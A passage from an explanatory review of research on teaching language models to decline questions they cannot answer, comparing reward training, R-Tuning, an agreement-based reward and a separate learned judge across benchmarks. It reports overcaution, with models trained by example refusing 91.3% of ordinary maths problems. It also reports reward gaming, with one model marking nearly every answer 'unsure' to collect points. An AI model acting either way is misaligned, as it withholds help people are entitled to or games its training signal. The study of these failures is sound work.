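These shares are calculated from the reported coverage and error rates, averaged over both thresholds. Reward training mostly made the model more cautious, and the differences between the four versions of the training varied too much from run to run to be reliable. The learned judge produced 11 more right answers per 100 questions than the simple filter, and about the same number of wrong ones.

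The learned judge clearly improved monitoring. Its AUROC was 0.85, versus 0.78 for the simple filter on the same answers. At the 65% threshold, both showed answers to about 40% of the questions, but 84% of the answers shown by the learned judge were right, versus 77% for the filter. A stricter criterion can't explain the difference, because coverage was the same.

Separate judges may not be better than rewards in general. Each run of reward training used only 504 questions, while the judge learned from 2,000. TruthRL also had a better way of checking answers than these researchers, who required an exact match with a list. In a sample of 150 replies, exact matching marked 40 correct ones as wrong. Still, the judge needed far less computing time than reward training, and developers can add one without changing the model's knowledge.

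### New subjects

Training by example often made models decline almost everything outside the subject they had trained on, but training by reward causes less of this problem. After training on CRAG, TruthRL's Llama model got 84.6% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right, up from 83.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. The version trained by example, using R-Tuning, declined 91.3% of the same problems and got 2.4% right.

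An and Xu found a similar contrast with a reward based on agreement between a model's own answers. The model answers a question ten times and, after each answer, marks it "sure" or "unsure". A program groups the answers by meaning. An answer in a group of five or more earns a point if marked "sure", and any other answer earns a point if marked "unsure". Correct answers earn a separate reward. Without that reward, the model marked almost every answer "unsure", apparently because it could earn points for varied wrong answers by marking them that way.

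They trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel only, as they had with R-Tuning, and counted "unsure" as an abstention.

| Test | Original model, right | R-Tuning, right | Agreement reward, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ParaRel | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

Out of every 100 TriviaQA questions, the original model got 68 right and 32 wrong. The published scores imply that the rewarded model declined about 3 of those 68 and about 16 of those 32. R-Tuning had led to declining about half of the known questions and three-quarters of the unknown ones. The rewarded model was less cautious but much better at choosing which questions to decline. It still lost about 40% of its right answers on Natural Questions. Checking whether a model's answers agree also can't detect a mistake that the model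 makes every time.

GracefulRL's mathematics training carried over to AbstentionBench, the set of questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. The trained model scored 0.68 with the most cautious instruction, while a standard version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.59. The score combines how many of these questions the model declined with how many of its abstentions were appropriate. It doesn't count correct answers to answerable questions, so the trained model may have given fewer correct answers.

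The learned judge also kept some of its advantage on Natural Questions, where its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the simple filter. But 43% of the answers it showed were wrong under exact matching, far more than either threshold allowed. Under the scoring rule, declining every question would have scored slightly higher than the judge did. The judge still ranked these answers fairly well, but the probabilities it had learned on trivia questions were too high for this set. A developer could correct them with a few hundred graded answers from the new subject.
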